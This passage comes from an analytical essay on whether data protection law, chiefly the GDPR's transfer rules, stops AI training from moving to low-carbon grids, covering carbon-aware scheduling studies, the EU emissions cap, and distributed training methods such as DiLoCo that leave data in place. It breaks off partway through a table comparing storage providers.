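Spare capacity made far more difference. In the final version, the researchers gave every region the same number of machines and assumed that half were idle. Work moved from the dirtiest region to the cleanest, from the second dirtiest to the second cleanest, and so on. The emissions saving fell from 96% to 52%. In the first version, where they estimated each region's capacity from internet traffic, it fell from 98% to 28%. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of idle capacity cut world emissions by about one percentage point.

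Another result from Sukprasert and colleagues weakens the other side's best argument, that legal caution leads a company to approve only one or two foreign sites. They compared moving a job once, to the region with the lowest average carbon intensity, with moving it every hour to whichever region was cleanest at the time. Hourly moves saved less than 10 grams per kilowatt-hour more, even though the comparison treated moves as free. A company that has approved one very clean site therefore already has most of the benefit, and a company in Poland can use a site in Sweden, where Chapter V requires no approval.

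For long training runs, waiting for cleaner power in the same place is a poor substitute for moving to a cleaner grid. A week-long job with 24 hours to spare cut its emissions by only about 3%, even if it could pause and resume. Long jobs matter most for emissions. In Google's records, the 1% of jobs that ran for more than a week accounted for 90% of resource use.

### Later studies from the same group

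Two later studies share authors with this one and also use average intensities, so they extend the work more than they independently confirm it. In the first, *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues simulated sending web requests to 32 Google data centres, again with electricity data from 2020 to 2022. Emissions fell by 63% for European requests confined to Europe and by 43% for American requests confined to the United States. Without a geographical limit, sending everything to Quebec and Ontario could cut emissions by almost 100% for both groups.

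This is the best evidence here against the view because, by its estimate, staying in Europe means forgoing a reduction equal to more than a third of the original emissions. But the study's ten European locations included neither Sweden nor Norway, so the limit on reductions within Europe reflects one company's network as well as geography. The best destinations were in Canada, where the adequacy decision may well apply. A customer tied to a single cloud provider could still face a similar gap, since it can use only that provider's sites.

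*CarbonEdge* (Wu, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) looked at much shorter distances. It collected carbon intensities for 148 zones throughout 2023. Among Bern, Munich, Graz, Lyon and Milan, which are a few hundred kilometres apart, the dirtiest zone averaged 10.8 times the intensity of the cleanest. All of these cities except Bern are in the EEA, and Switzerland has an adequacy decision. In a simulation of small data centres that serve nearby users, choosing cleaner sites cut emissions by 67.8% in Europe and 49.5% in the United States, and added less than 5.5 milliseconds of delay each way.

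The researchers also found that, of 496 such data centres in Europe and the United States, 78% had another within 1,000 kilometres where emissions would be more than 20% lower. These sites handle quick requests and would not suit a large training run, but the electricity data still shows that a much cleaner grid can be close by.

### The emissions from moving the data

Sukprasert and colleagues left out the emissions from moving data. Guo, Su and colleagues (2025) estimated them in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*. They used maps of the physical internet to trace the likely routes between cloud regions, identified the equipment along each route, and multiplied its energy use by the carbon intensity of the local grid. They concluded that earlier methods had underestimated these emissions by up to two or three times. However, their power figures for network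 equipment are more than ten years old, so newer equipment might use less energy.

Moving a job cuts emissions if

E × (I₁ − I₂) > D × c,

where E is the job's energy use in kilowatt-hours, I₁ and I₂ are the carbon intensities at the old and new sites, D is the amount of data in gigabytes and c is the emissions from sending one gigabyte. The formula assumes that both sites use the same amount of energy.

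One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a small job in Virginia that uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours and has 500 gigabytes of input and output. It emits about 20 grams when run locally. A site in the north-western United States would cut that to 5 grams, but sending the data would add about 100, so the move would increase emissions fivefold. A second job has the same amount of data but needs ten times as much computing, and would emit about 200 grams in Virginia. In Sweden it would emit 10 grams, plus about 170 for the data, so moving it would save only 20 grams.

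Large training runs are very different because they do so much computing on each gigabyte. Suppose the 10 GWh run needs 50 terabytes of data. At the rate of 0.023 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte that Vergallo and colleagues used in the Follow-the-Sun study, sending it takes

50,000 × 0.023 = 1,150 kilowatt-hours,

which is about 0.01% of the energy for the run. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that emits 460 kilograms. Guo and colleagues' figure for the route from Virginia to Sweden works out at 0.34 grams per gigabyte, or only 17 kilograms for the whole dataset. The two estimates differ by a factor of 27, but both are tiny beside the 3,280 tonnes that the run would save in Sweden according to the table.

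Even at the higher rate, the run would need to move about 400 petabytes, or 8,000 times as much data, before the network's emissions cancelled out a saving of 380 grams per kilowatt-hour. Sending the data would take hours, which would be a nuisance for a job that moves often but would hardly matter for a run that moves once and then trains for ten weeks.

### When average and marginal figures disagree

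The case for Norway and Sweden looks very strong when based on average carbon intensity, but using marginal intensity, the emissions caused by one more kilowatt-hour of demand, can lead to the opposite conclusion.

In a hypothetical example, grid A runs mostly on hydropower, averages 40 grams and exports its surplus to a neighbour. If a data centre in grid A uses more electricity, exports fall and a gas plant in the neighbouring country burns more fuel to replace them, so the marginal figure is about 450 grams. Grid B gets much of its electricity from coal and averages 400 grams, but it is a windy night, the power lines out of the region are full, and operators are turning wind turbines down. More demand in grid B would use wind power that would otherwise be wasted, so the marginal figure is close to zero.

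Moving a job from B to A saves 360 grams per kilowatt-hour by the average figures but adds 450 grams by the marginal ones. For a 10 GWh run, that means saving 3,600 tonnes or adding 4,500, if conditions stayed the same. In reality they would change from hour to hour.

Europe has something like grid A. According to Electricity Maps, Germany imported 16.3 terawatt-hours from France in 2025 and about 6.2 from Norway. If new data centres in Norway use power that would have gone to Germany, German gas or coal plants may have to replace some of it. Norway's average of 30 grams does not include those emissions.

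This effect probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates. The Follow-the-Sun simulation used marginal figures and showed a saving of 5.9%, while Sukprasert and colleagues' averages give a saving of more than 90% for moving European work to Sweden. The studies also cover different years and jobs, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

If moving training within Europe saves little at the margin, then European law may not be preventing much of a saving either. But the cleanest place at the margin could be anywhere that wind or solar power is going to waste, including a country without an adequacy decision. Guo and colleagues mention the growing amount of unused solar power in California, for example. The table contains only averages, so it cannot rule out such a site. The claim that the cleanest grids are within legal reach is therefore well supported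 for the emissions an organisation reports, but less certain for those it causes.

### Moves to dirtier grids

Companies also move work to save money, and cheap electricity is often dirtier. Schmid and colleagues studied one form of this, carbon leakage, in which companies move work to countries with weaker climate policies to avoid the cost of stricter ones. In the short term, a company might send computing jobs to an existing data centre in such a country. In the longer term, it might build its next data centre there. They drew on company reports, earlier studies and expert interviews, and found no previous research on leakage in data centres.

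They concluded that leakage is probably moderate, because data centre companies can pass higher costs on to their customers and AI companies currently care more about growing quickly than about small cost differences. One expert told them that even the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 did not cause a major move out of Europe by data centres that rent space to other companies.

Climate policy also explains only part of the price gap. The researchers estimated that German data centres spent about €2 billion on electricity in 2022 and would have paid about €0.75 billion at American industrial prices. Rising carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 accounted for about €220 million of the German bill. A company that left for cheaper power would mostly be avoiding costs other than carbon prices, but the effect on emissions would be the same.

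Schmid and colleagues list the GDPR among the limits on leakage because it partly prevents companies from sending work that involves Europeans' data abroad. They do not estimate the size of this effect, which is also accidental. A company may move training from Sweden to Poland without making a transfer under the GDPR, although the move raises emissions about thirteenfold on the table's figures.

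### What the EU emissions cap changes

The EU Emissions Trading System complicates all of these calculations because it caps total emissions from power plants and heavy industry in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Plants must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances. If a training run leaves Poland and a Polish coal plant burns less fuel, the plant can sell its spare allowances to another plant or factory, which can then emit more. If the cap is completely fixed, total emissions stay the same.

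A training run that leaves Europe also frees allowances there, but it adds emissions where it goes. The United States has no national cap, only regional ones, and Schmid and colleagues note that much of the growth in American data centres is outside those regions. The figures below apply the national averages to a 10 GWh run. The last column assumes that other European companies use every allowance the run frees.

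| Move | Change without the cap | Change with a fixed EU cap |
|---|---|---|
| Poland to Norway | −5,140 t | 0 |
| Germany to an American state with no cap | −120 t | +3,690 t |
| An American state with no cap to Sweden | −3,280 t | −3,690 t |

The second row is the most surprising. The move could add thousands of tonnes to the world's emissions, but it looks harmless in a company's accounts because the American and German averages are almost the same. A transfer rule that happened to stop this move would help the climate. In the third row, the saving is larger than the averages suggest, because the new work does not raise Europe's total.

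These are extreme cases. The EU cancels some surplus allowances through a reserve, so part of the saving from a move within Europe can last. Politicians may also find it easier to tighten the cap if demand for allowances is low. Still, because of the cap, people who want looser transfer rules cannot assume that moving work out of a dirty European grid cuts world emissions by the full amount. Those who point to the clean grids of Norway and Sweden have the same problem, since their main example is a move under the cap.

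### Data that starts outside Europe

The table applies to an exporter in the EEA. A company in Asia with customer records there may face stricter rules at home, and the cleanest sites may be unavailable to it. Sukprasert and colleagues found that confinement to Asia removed more than half of the largest possible saving, which gives a rough idea of what such a company could lose. No actual law confines data to Asia as a whole, and a law that kept data in a single country could remove more of the saving.

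The GDPR allows companies to bring data into Europe, but it can make the move less attractive. If a company in Singapore hires a Swedish cloud company to train on its customers' records, the Swedish company has to follow the GDPR's rules for processors because it is in the EU. According to the EDPB, sending personal data back to the client counts as a transfer, even if the data came from Singapore and describes only people there. Standard contractual clauses have a version for this situation with lighter duties than usual, but a cautious foreign company might still prefer a site with dirtier power at home to a new set of European obligations. This is a more plausible way for the GDPR to raise emissions than keeping Polish data out of Virginia, but none of the studies above measures it.

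### Clean sites that are already full

A clean, lawful site can take on AI work only if it has free processors. Experts told Schmid and colleagues that companies were using at least 80% of the world's AI processors. The researchers estimated that AI used 43 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and assumed that half of this work could technically run elsewhere. But with only a fifth of capacity free, other sites could take on at most 8.6 terawatt-hours of it. By the rule of thumb from Sukprasert and colleagues, that much idle capacity would cut emissions by around 20%, compared with 96% if capacity were unlimited.

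The cleanest places also have few data centres. In Schmid and colleagues' estimate for 22 large operators in 2023, data centres in the United States used 42% of the electricity, those in China 20% and those in the whole EU 16%. Norway's used 0.4%, roughly 800 GWh. A 10 GWh run spread over ten weeks needs about 6 megawatts, which a country with that much capacity could probably provide. But a run that drew 300 megawatts for 100 days would use 720 GWh, nearly as much as all the large Norwegian data centres in the estimate used in a year. Germany's AI work alone could need 12,500 GWh in 2028.

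New data centres could ease the shortage, but they need grid connections, and many places have a queue for these. Schmid and colleagues argue that developers probably care more about getting enough electricity in time than about differences in its price. Developers probably care even less about carbon emissions.

Hanafy and colleagues found a related problem when many customers follow the same signal. In their simulation of eight American locations, every request went to the same place at some hours, so peak demand in the most popular location could rise to eight times its normal level. A cloud company would have to buy more servers to meet that demand, and manufacturing them also causes emissions.

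Supporters of the view can fairly say that the GDPR did not cause this scarcity, but scarcity makes legal limits matter more. If Norway has room, a Polish company's emissions don't depend on whether the law rules out a clean site elsewhere. If Norway, Sweden, Iceland and Switzerland are full, the company can try France, at 56 grams, or a Canadian site that the adequacy decision covers. Once those are full too, each clean site that the law rules out keeps some work on a dirtier grid. The 300-tonne limit calculated from the table therefore holds for one run that finds space in Norway, but would be too low if every European developer tried to move at once.

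## The view that training can be spread across countries while the data stays put

Some computer scientists think a model can be trained on data from several countries without moving the data. They would leave each country's records where they are, train a copy of the model next to them, and send only model updates across the border. Hospitals in Warsaw and Virginia could then train one model together without sharing patient records. The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a training run needs all its data in one place, so that any limit on moving the data also limits where the run can happen.

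Geo-distributed training means training one model at several distant sites. Companies may do it simply because no single site has enough processors or power. Federated learning is the version in which the data has to stay with whoever holds it. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), federated learning was designed for data on consumer devices, which developers could not collect centrally because of privacy or limited bandwidth.

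Lawyers dispute whether the model updates are themselves personal data, so leaving the records in place does not settle the legal question. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark for adapting language models in this way, warns that keeping the inputs inside each institution gives no formal guarantee against leaks through the updates.

### The first systems

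*Towards Geo-Distributed Machine Learning* (Cano, Weimer and colleagues, 2016) made an early case for training across countries while the data stays put. Large companies were collecting data in data centres around the world, and Microsoft staff told the researchers that the usual practice was to copy it all to one centre and train there. This used a lot of scarce, expensive bandwidth. It could also move raw data across national borders, which the researchers expected to become harder because of concerns about privacy and data sovereignty (a country's control over data from its territory).

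In their system, raw data never leaves its data centre. They argued this made the system "structurally more amenable" to legal limits. However, they did not examine any particular law, and listed regulatory compliance and privacy among the problems still to solve.

They also worked out when the method saves traffic. Suppose there are N training examples, n of them at the largest site, and each example consists of s numbers. Copying the rest to the largest site means sending (N − n) × s numbers. In their method, each of P sites sends two lists of numbers per round, each as long as the model's list of parameters, d. Over T rounds, this uses less traffic if

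2 × P × d × T < (N − n) × s.

Suppose four sites hold 100 million examples in total, 40 million of them at the largest site, and each example consists of 100 numbers. Copying the other sites' data to the largest site means sending 6 billion numbers. If the data stays put, training a model that has a million parameters and needs seven rounds means sending 56 million numbers, less than a hundredth as many.

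Cano and colleagues tested the system in simulations and in a real deployment across continents. It cut traffic by several orders of magnitude, and training took less than five times as long as it did with the copied data. But they studied only linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks and needed fewer than seven rounds.

Hsieh's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Systems for Highly-Distributed and Rapidly-Growing Data* (2019), presented a system called Gaia that aimed to remove the delay as well. Gaia saves bandwidth between data centres by holding back updates it estimates to be insignificant. Hsieh reports that it made training on scattered data as fast as training within one data centre. Hsieh also claims that delay and cost can fall by one to two orders of magnitude, but that figure covers all the systems in the thesis, including one for searching video.

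### Why ordinary training fails over long distances

The standard way to train a neural network on many processors is data-parallel training. Each group of processors holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own batch of data. The groups then average their gradients, and none can take the next step until the average is ready. This works well inside a data centre, where connections are very fast.

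Averaging gradients between distant sites at every step is extremely slow. A model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes per value, produces 24 gigabytes of gradients per step. That is 192 gigabits, which takes about 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second. If the average takes as long to come back, the processors wait 77 seconds at each step. If a step needs five seconds of computing, they would be working only about 6% of the time. Over 100,000 steps, the waiting would add up to 89 days.

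Avoiding this requires a very fast link. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) reports a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight data centres, with steps of one second. Data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the processors busy 95% of the time. The paper, from Google, proposes an alternative.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

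That alternative builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. The sites exchange updates once every few hundred steps instead of at every step. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, in the ordinary way, without contacting the others.
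3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, records how far and in what direction its copy has moved.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, carrying over some of the direction from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
6. Every site receives the new shared model, and the next round begins.

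With k sites, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/k) × the sum of (old shared parameters − site's new parameters).

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 in Warsaw, 0.94 in Stockholm and 0.98 in London. The decreases are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06. Douillard and colleagues multiply the outer update by 0.7, which on its own would lower the shared value to 0.958. Momentum from earlier rounds then makes the decrease a little larger or smaller.

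For the 12-billion-parameter model, the table shows what each site sends during 100 steps. It receives a similar amount in return.

| Updates exchanged | Bits per value | Sent per 100 steps | Time at 5 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 2,400 GB | 64 minutes |
| Every 100 steps | 16 | 24 GB | 38 seconds |
| Every 500 steps | 16 | 4.8 GB | 8 seconds |
| Every 100 steps | 4 | 6 GB | 10 seconds |

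If the sites take 100 seconds to run 100 steps and then stop to exchange a 16-bit update, they spend about 57% of the time computing. They can avoid most of the waiting by continuing to train while the update travels.

DiLoCo sends much less than data-parallel training, but it can still send far more than moving the data would. Horoi and colleagues train on 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, with about 2 million tokens per step for their largest models. On the same basis, a 12-billion-parameter model would need 240 billion tokens and 120,000 steps. At roughly four bytes per token, the text comes to about 1 terabyte. If sites exchanged 16-bit updates every 100 steps, each would send about 29 terabytes, or 30 times as much. So Cano and colleagues' bandwidth argument no longer holds for large language models trained on text, and the main reason to leave text in place is legal. The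 argument might still hold for large collections of medical scans or video.

### How well the models turn out

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on language models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The 150-million-parameter model reached 15.02 when eight sites exchanged updates every 500 steps, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of computing. A single site that made eight times as many updates in sequence reached 14.72, the best result, but took eight times as long.

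Exchanging updates less often raised perplexity only slightly at first. With 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50, perplexity was 2.9% higher and traffic was one-twentieth as large.

However, adding sites can lower the model's quality. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, more sites also meant more total computing, but Horoi and colleagues hold the total constant and report that quality falls as the number of sites or local steps grows. They attribute this to the copies drifting apart, which makes the average of their changes a worse guide to what the model should learn. IsoLoCo, their replacement for simple averaging, recovers much of the loss in tests with up to 128 workers.

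Later projects used larger models and real distances. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes training with workers in three countries. In *DiLoCoX* (2025), Qi, Zhu and colleagues trained a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network. DiLoCo alone would have been too slow. In their example, with three clusters, a 100-billion-parameter model and four bytes per value, each exchange involves 533 gigabytes and takes 1.18 hours, while 500 one-second training steps take about eight minutes. They therefore compressed the updates and sent each one while the next round of training was running. This made training 357 times as fast as ordinary gradient averaging over the same network, with what they call negligible harm to the model.

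### What happened when Google trained across four regions

DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that wait. Groups of processors called learners each train their own copy of the model, and a central synchroniser collects their changes. The synchroniser divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges them in turn, one at each step, while the learners keep training. It can go ahead with as few as one learner, although it normally waits briefly for others.

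In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the American Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. Training ran about as fast as with all eight in one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), gives the bandwidth as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per value, one piece of the model is about a gigabyte, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at those speeds. The result is therefore plausible if training steps take a few seconds.

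The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more bandwidth. In addition, all the learners were in one country, so the test covered long distances without crossing a national border.

The paper reports speed for the 12-billion-parameter run but compares quality only for smaller models. The figures below are average scores on standard tests, from training runs with no hardware failures.

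| Model size | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data-parallel | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The team's conclusion that the two methods perform equally well is fair for text at the two larger sizes, but Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on images at all three.

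When a learner fails, the others carry on and the synchroniser gives the missing one no weight. After a short interruption, the learner resumes and catches up through the normal exchanges. After a long one, it copies the current model from another learner. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful training, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that can drop failed machines and continue. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these simulated failures scored about the same as one trained without them.

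### What such training needs from long-haul fibre

Telecoms engineers normally design long-distance links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) asked whether DiLoCo-style training needs links that reliable. Reddy simulated four sites that exchange updates through a hub over optical fibre and measured how much worse the model became as the link deteriorated.

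On a small task, training needed 5 bits per value instead of the usual 16, and a site could miss 2% of the rounds. Using 5 bits tripled the number of updates that a 1,000-kilometre link could carry. Allowing sites to miss rounds added only another 6%.

A few bits still have to arrive intact. The compression method divides the update into blocks of 32 values, and the values in each block share a number that sets their scale. An error in one value does little damage, but an error in the scale distorts the whole block. In a test on a language model with 70 million parameters, corrupting one in a million scale bits ruined the training run.

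These requirements come from a model with only 22,000 parameters. One bit per value was enough for the language model early in training, but Reddy stopped long before it had finished learning, and the same 1-bit method failed on the small task. The results suggest that training needs between 1 and 5 bits per value. Nobody yet knows how many a large model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small and errors may matter more.

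The study also shows that the fibre itself isn't the obstacle. In its simulation, one wavelength of light could carry about 52 billion 16-bit values per second over 1,000 kilometres, enough to send the 12-billion-parameter update in a quarter of a second. A large company that controlled whole wavelengths could exchange updates far more often than one that rents a few gigabits per second.

### What changes when the law keeps the data in place

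Most of these experiments treat the problem as one of bandwidth. The developers start with one large dataset, shuffle it, and give each site a share, so every site gets a similar mixture. If a share is too small, they can send more data. A law that keeps records in their country of origin rules out both the shuffling and the extra data.

The first problem is uneven data, which researchers call non-IID data. A Polish hospital and a Swedish one have different patients, treatments and record-keeping habits. When each trains a copy of the model for hundreds of steps, each copy shifts towards what suits that hospital's patients, and averaging the copies may not produce the model that suits everyone.

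Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ. Its error is θ² on Warsaw's records and 9 × (θ − 10)² on Stockholm's. The total error is lowest when θ is 9. But if each site trains until it minimizes its own error, Warsaw arrives at 0 and Stockholm at 10, and the average is 5. Further rounds produce the same result. Taking fewer steps between exchanges brings the answer closer to 9 but increases the traffic that DiLoCo is meant to reduce.

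In 2019, Hsieh called the problem "largely overlooked" and gave the example of cameras, which photograph different groups of people depending on where they are. Several of the studies here have since tested it, though mostly with small models.

| Work | Model tested with uneven data | How the data differed between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 60–400 million parameters | Groups of similar web text |
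| Al Asif and colleagues | 15 million parameters | One language per site |
| *HALoS* | Small six-layer model | One Shakespeare character's lines per site |
| Reddy | 22,000 parameters | Artificial data |
| Decoupled DiLoCo team | None reported | Not applicable |

Douillard and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They sorted web text into groups by content and gave each site a different group. Training improved the model more slowly at first than with shuffled data, but with eight sites the final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 for shuffled data. The models in these tests usually began with 24,000 steps of ordinary training on the same dataset, which would be impossible if nobody could bring the data together. But starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

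*HALoS* (2025) describes a system for training over slow networks. With each Shakespeare character's lines at a separate site, the system reached 50% accuracy 1.6 times as fast as a rival system. But adding momentum to the shared update, which works well in DiLoCo, lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. If the sites' updates conflict, momentum can carry the conflict into later rounds.

Sites with slow processors or little data are another difficulty. In an ordinary cluster, engineers can give a slow machine less to do and send the rest of its data elsewhere. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) tested training without this option. Five workers each had text in one language and took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The workers didn't wait for one another, so the fastest, which had the English text, provided 58.2% of all updates. The two slowest provided 6.4% and 5.6%, and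 by the time their updates arrived, the shared model had already changed about 14 to 16 times.

HeLoCo compares each part of a late update with the direction in which the shared model is moving, and corrects the parts that conflict. This helped most for workers with moderate delays and less for the slowest two, whose main problem was that they contributed so few updates. Giving slow workers fewer steps per round evened out contributions to between 19% and 22% per worker, but did not consistently produce better models.

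Waiting for every worker can also slow training. In another test, four workers took one second per step and the fifth took 15. After the same amount of time, HeLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 22% lower than that of a system that waited. When four of the five workers were slow, the system that waited did slightly better. These were very small models early in training, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones, but countries would face a similar choice between making the best-equipped country wait and letting the model learn mainly from that country's people.

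Duplicates are harder to find across borders. Developers normally remove them by comparing records across the whole dataset. If a patient has been treated in both Warsaw and Stockholm, neither hospital can tell from its own files, so the patient counts twice. The same patient might be in Warsaw's training data and Stockholm's test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The hospitals could exchange coded fingerprints of their records, but these may well be pseudonymised personal data. Simple fingerprints also fail to match if the hospitals spell a name differently.

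Faults are also harder to investigate, because an outside contractor's remote access from a third country still counts as a transfer. When a site breaks down, the model loses that site's data as well as its computing power. In Google's tests, the remaining learners had other shares of the same dataset, but if the only Polish site fails, the model stops learning from Polish patients until the site is running again.

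Google's experiments show that distant sites can train a model with billions of parameters over ordinary network links. The smaller experiments suggest that uneven data is manageable for models with up to 400 million parameters. None of them involved training a model with billions of parameters on data that had to stay in different countries, which the proposal would require.

Adapting an existing model may be more realistic for hospitals. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* describes sites that start with a pretrained language model, leave most of it unchanged and train a set of task-specific parameters. If those parameters made up 1% of a 12-billion-parameter model, each update would be 240 megabytes and take less than half a second to send at 5 gigabits per second. This solves the bandwidth problem, but the data is still just as uneven across sites.

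### What this means for clean electricity

Spatial shifting is not possible when the data cannot move, because the work that uses the data has to stay with it. A scheduler can still choose when each site trains and how much, which researchers call carbon-aware federated learning. One example is *Green Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client and Time Slot Scheduling*, the paper with the blunt view of data sovereignty described earlier.

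The run's emissions are the sum of each site's energy use multiplied by its carbon intensity. If every record has to contribute equally, the amount of data at each site largely determines how much energy that site uses. The scheduler can then only try to run each site during hours when its carbon intensity is lower.

The example below assumes that an organisation has equal amounts of data in Poland, Germany and Sweden and needs 10 gigawatt-hours for training. It uses the average intensities given earlier, which are 544, 381 and 41 grams per kilowatt-hour respectively.

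| Arrangement | Poland | Germany | Sweden | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays put, equal work | 3.33 GWh | 3.33 GWh | 3.33 GWh | 3,220 t |
| Data stays put, more work in Sweden | 1.67 GWh | 3.33 GWh | 5 GWh | 2,382 t |
| All data moves to Sweden | 0 | 0 | 10 GWh | 410 t |

Shifting work towards Sweden cuts emissions by 26%, but the model then trains three times as much on Swedish records as on Polish ones, and may serve Polish patients less well. Moving all the data to Sweden cuts emissions by 87% and lets the developers shuffle it. The GDPR's transfer rules allow the move because all three countries are in the EEA. A European organisation that left its data in place out of caution about transfers could therefore produce much higher emissions and face a harder engineering problem. The proposal makes more sense if a localisation law actually requires the records to stay in their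 country.

Choosing better hours would probably save much less. In the simulations described earlier, pausing in one place saved 6.5% on average for jobs of up to 16 hours and about 3% for a week-long job. Sites that train together might save more if they have clean power at different times, but a pause at one site also affects the others.

Two experiments suggest that sites can join or leave during training with little effect on the model's quality, at least when every site has similar data. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of sites during training, such as from four to eight or from eight to four. The final quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on when it took place. Decoupled DiLoCo started with four learners and added up to twelve more for part of the run, to imitate processors that become free at certain times of day. With the total computing unchanged,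 a 2-billion-parameter model finished in 62% of the usual time and scored about the same. Neither experiment measured emissions, but a scheduler could use the same flexibility to run training at sites when they have solar or wind power.

Pauses could do more harm when the data is uneven, because the model stops learning from a whole population. In Reddy's small task, where each site missed between a fifth and a quarter of the rounds, the final error rose by 6.7% with short outages and by 15.9% with long ones. In a single run of the language model, the rise was only about 2% for both kinds. But its long outages lasted roughly eight rounds, while a site that stopped for eight hours would miss 58 rounds, if each round took 500 one-second steps.

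Pausing also leaves expensive processors idle. A site that trains only during the eight cleanest hours of the day needs three times as many processors to do the same work, and manufacturing them causes emissions. Distributed training may also need more computing. Horoi and colleagues found that quality falls with more sites, so a run might have to go on longer to produce an equally good model. If it needed 5% more electricity, that would cancel most of a 6.5% saving.

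Geo-distributed training may do more for the climate when the data is free to move. Clean sites are often too small for a large run, and a company that needs 300 megawatts is unlikely to find that much in Norway alone. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, it could look for 75 megawatts in each of Norway, Sweden, Iceland and France. By the earlier figures, the electricity's carbon intensity would average less than 40 grams per kilowatt-hour. All four countries are in the EEA, so the company could shuffle its data among them without making a transfer under the GDPR, and every site would train on a similar mixture.

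## The arguments for keeping the limits strict and for loosening them

Engineers who schedule jobs or split training across countries mostly treat data protection law as fixed, but privacy campaigners, regulators, cloud companies and politicians disagree about what it should be. They argue mainly about surveillance, cost and Europe's dependence on American technology, and rarely about carbon emissions, but the outcome will affect which sites a training run can use.

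### The case for strict limits

European law gives people the right to see their data, correct it, have it deleted in many cases and complain to a regulator. If a company could send the data anywhere, it could train abroad and leave those rights with little practical value. Article 44 of the GDPR therefore forbids transfers that undermine the protection people have in Europe.

Surveillance is the main worry. Besides the limits on access and the right to redress described earlier, the EDPB expects a foreign country to have clear rules on when authorities may obtain data and an independent body to oversee those authorities. Redress is probably the hardest of these protections for a foreigner to get. If a foreign intelligence agency copies the records of a woman in Kraków, she may never find out, may have no right to sue in the agency's country, and cannot vote out its government.

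The Vienna-based campaign group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has focused much of its work on this problem. In January 2025 it filed complaints against TikTok, Xiaomi and four other companies over transfers to China. It argued that companies cannot realistically shield Europeans' data from the Chinese state, and cited Xiaomi's own transparency reports as evidence that the authorities request and obtain personal data. It also argues that American law protects foreigners abroad from surveillance less well than it protects Americans, and called the 2023 EU-US framework largely a copy of its predecessor.

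A copy is also hard to recall once it has left. Under standard contractual clauses, an importer that can no longer protect the data has to return or delete it and certify the deletion, but the exporter often has to trust that certification. If local law forbids deletion, the importer only has to keep protecting what it holds, and the contract does not cover a copy that an authority has already taken. Training makes recall harder because it tends to produce extra copies. This is a good argument for checking a destination before the data leaves instead of relying on fines afterwards.

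The case for strict limits is weaker if it assumes that data is safe from surveillance in Europe. European intelligence agencies collect data too, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU can therefore hold a foreign country to a standard it cannot fully enforce on its own members. Still, people in the EU can challenge their governments' surveillance in national courts and at the European Court of Human Rights.

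### The case for judging transfers by their actual risk

*Cloud Computing in Support of Privacy and Security* (2024), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), makes the opposing case. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The firm and more than 90 member companies fund it. Large companies that use or sell cloud services have an interest in freer transfers, so the paper's examples need checking, but the argument is still worth answering.

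CIPL says that regulators focus on whether a foreign authority could in theory obtain data, and neglect how likely this is and how much harm it would do. It wants exporters to weigh both, along with the type of data, and then choose suitable safeguards. Since the Schrems II judgment, thousands of organisations have had to assess foreign legal systems themselves, which CIPL likens to privatising adequacy decisions. Small companies often lack the expertise to do this, so they may choose a local service out of caution. CIPL considers transfer conditions this hard to meet to be data localisation in practice.

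Its approach could change where a company stores data. In a hypothetical case, a company holds records on 2 million people and can store them with a small local provider or a large foreign one.

| Provider | Yearly chance of a break-in | Yearly chance of a foreign government demand | Average records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local | 1 in 100 | None | 20,000 |
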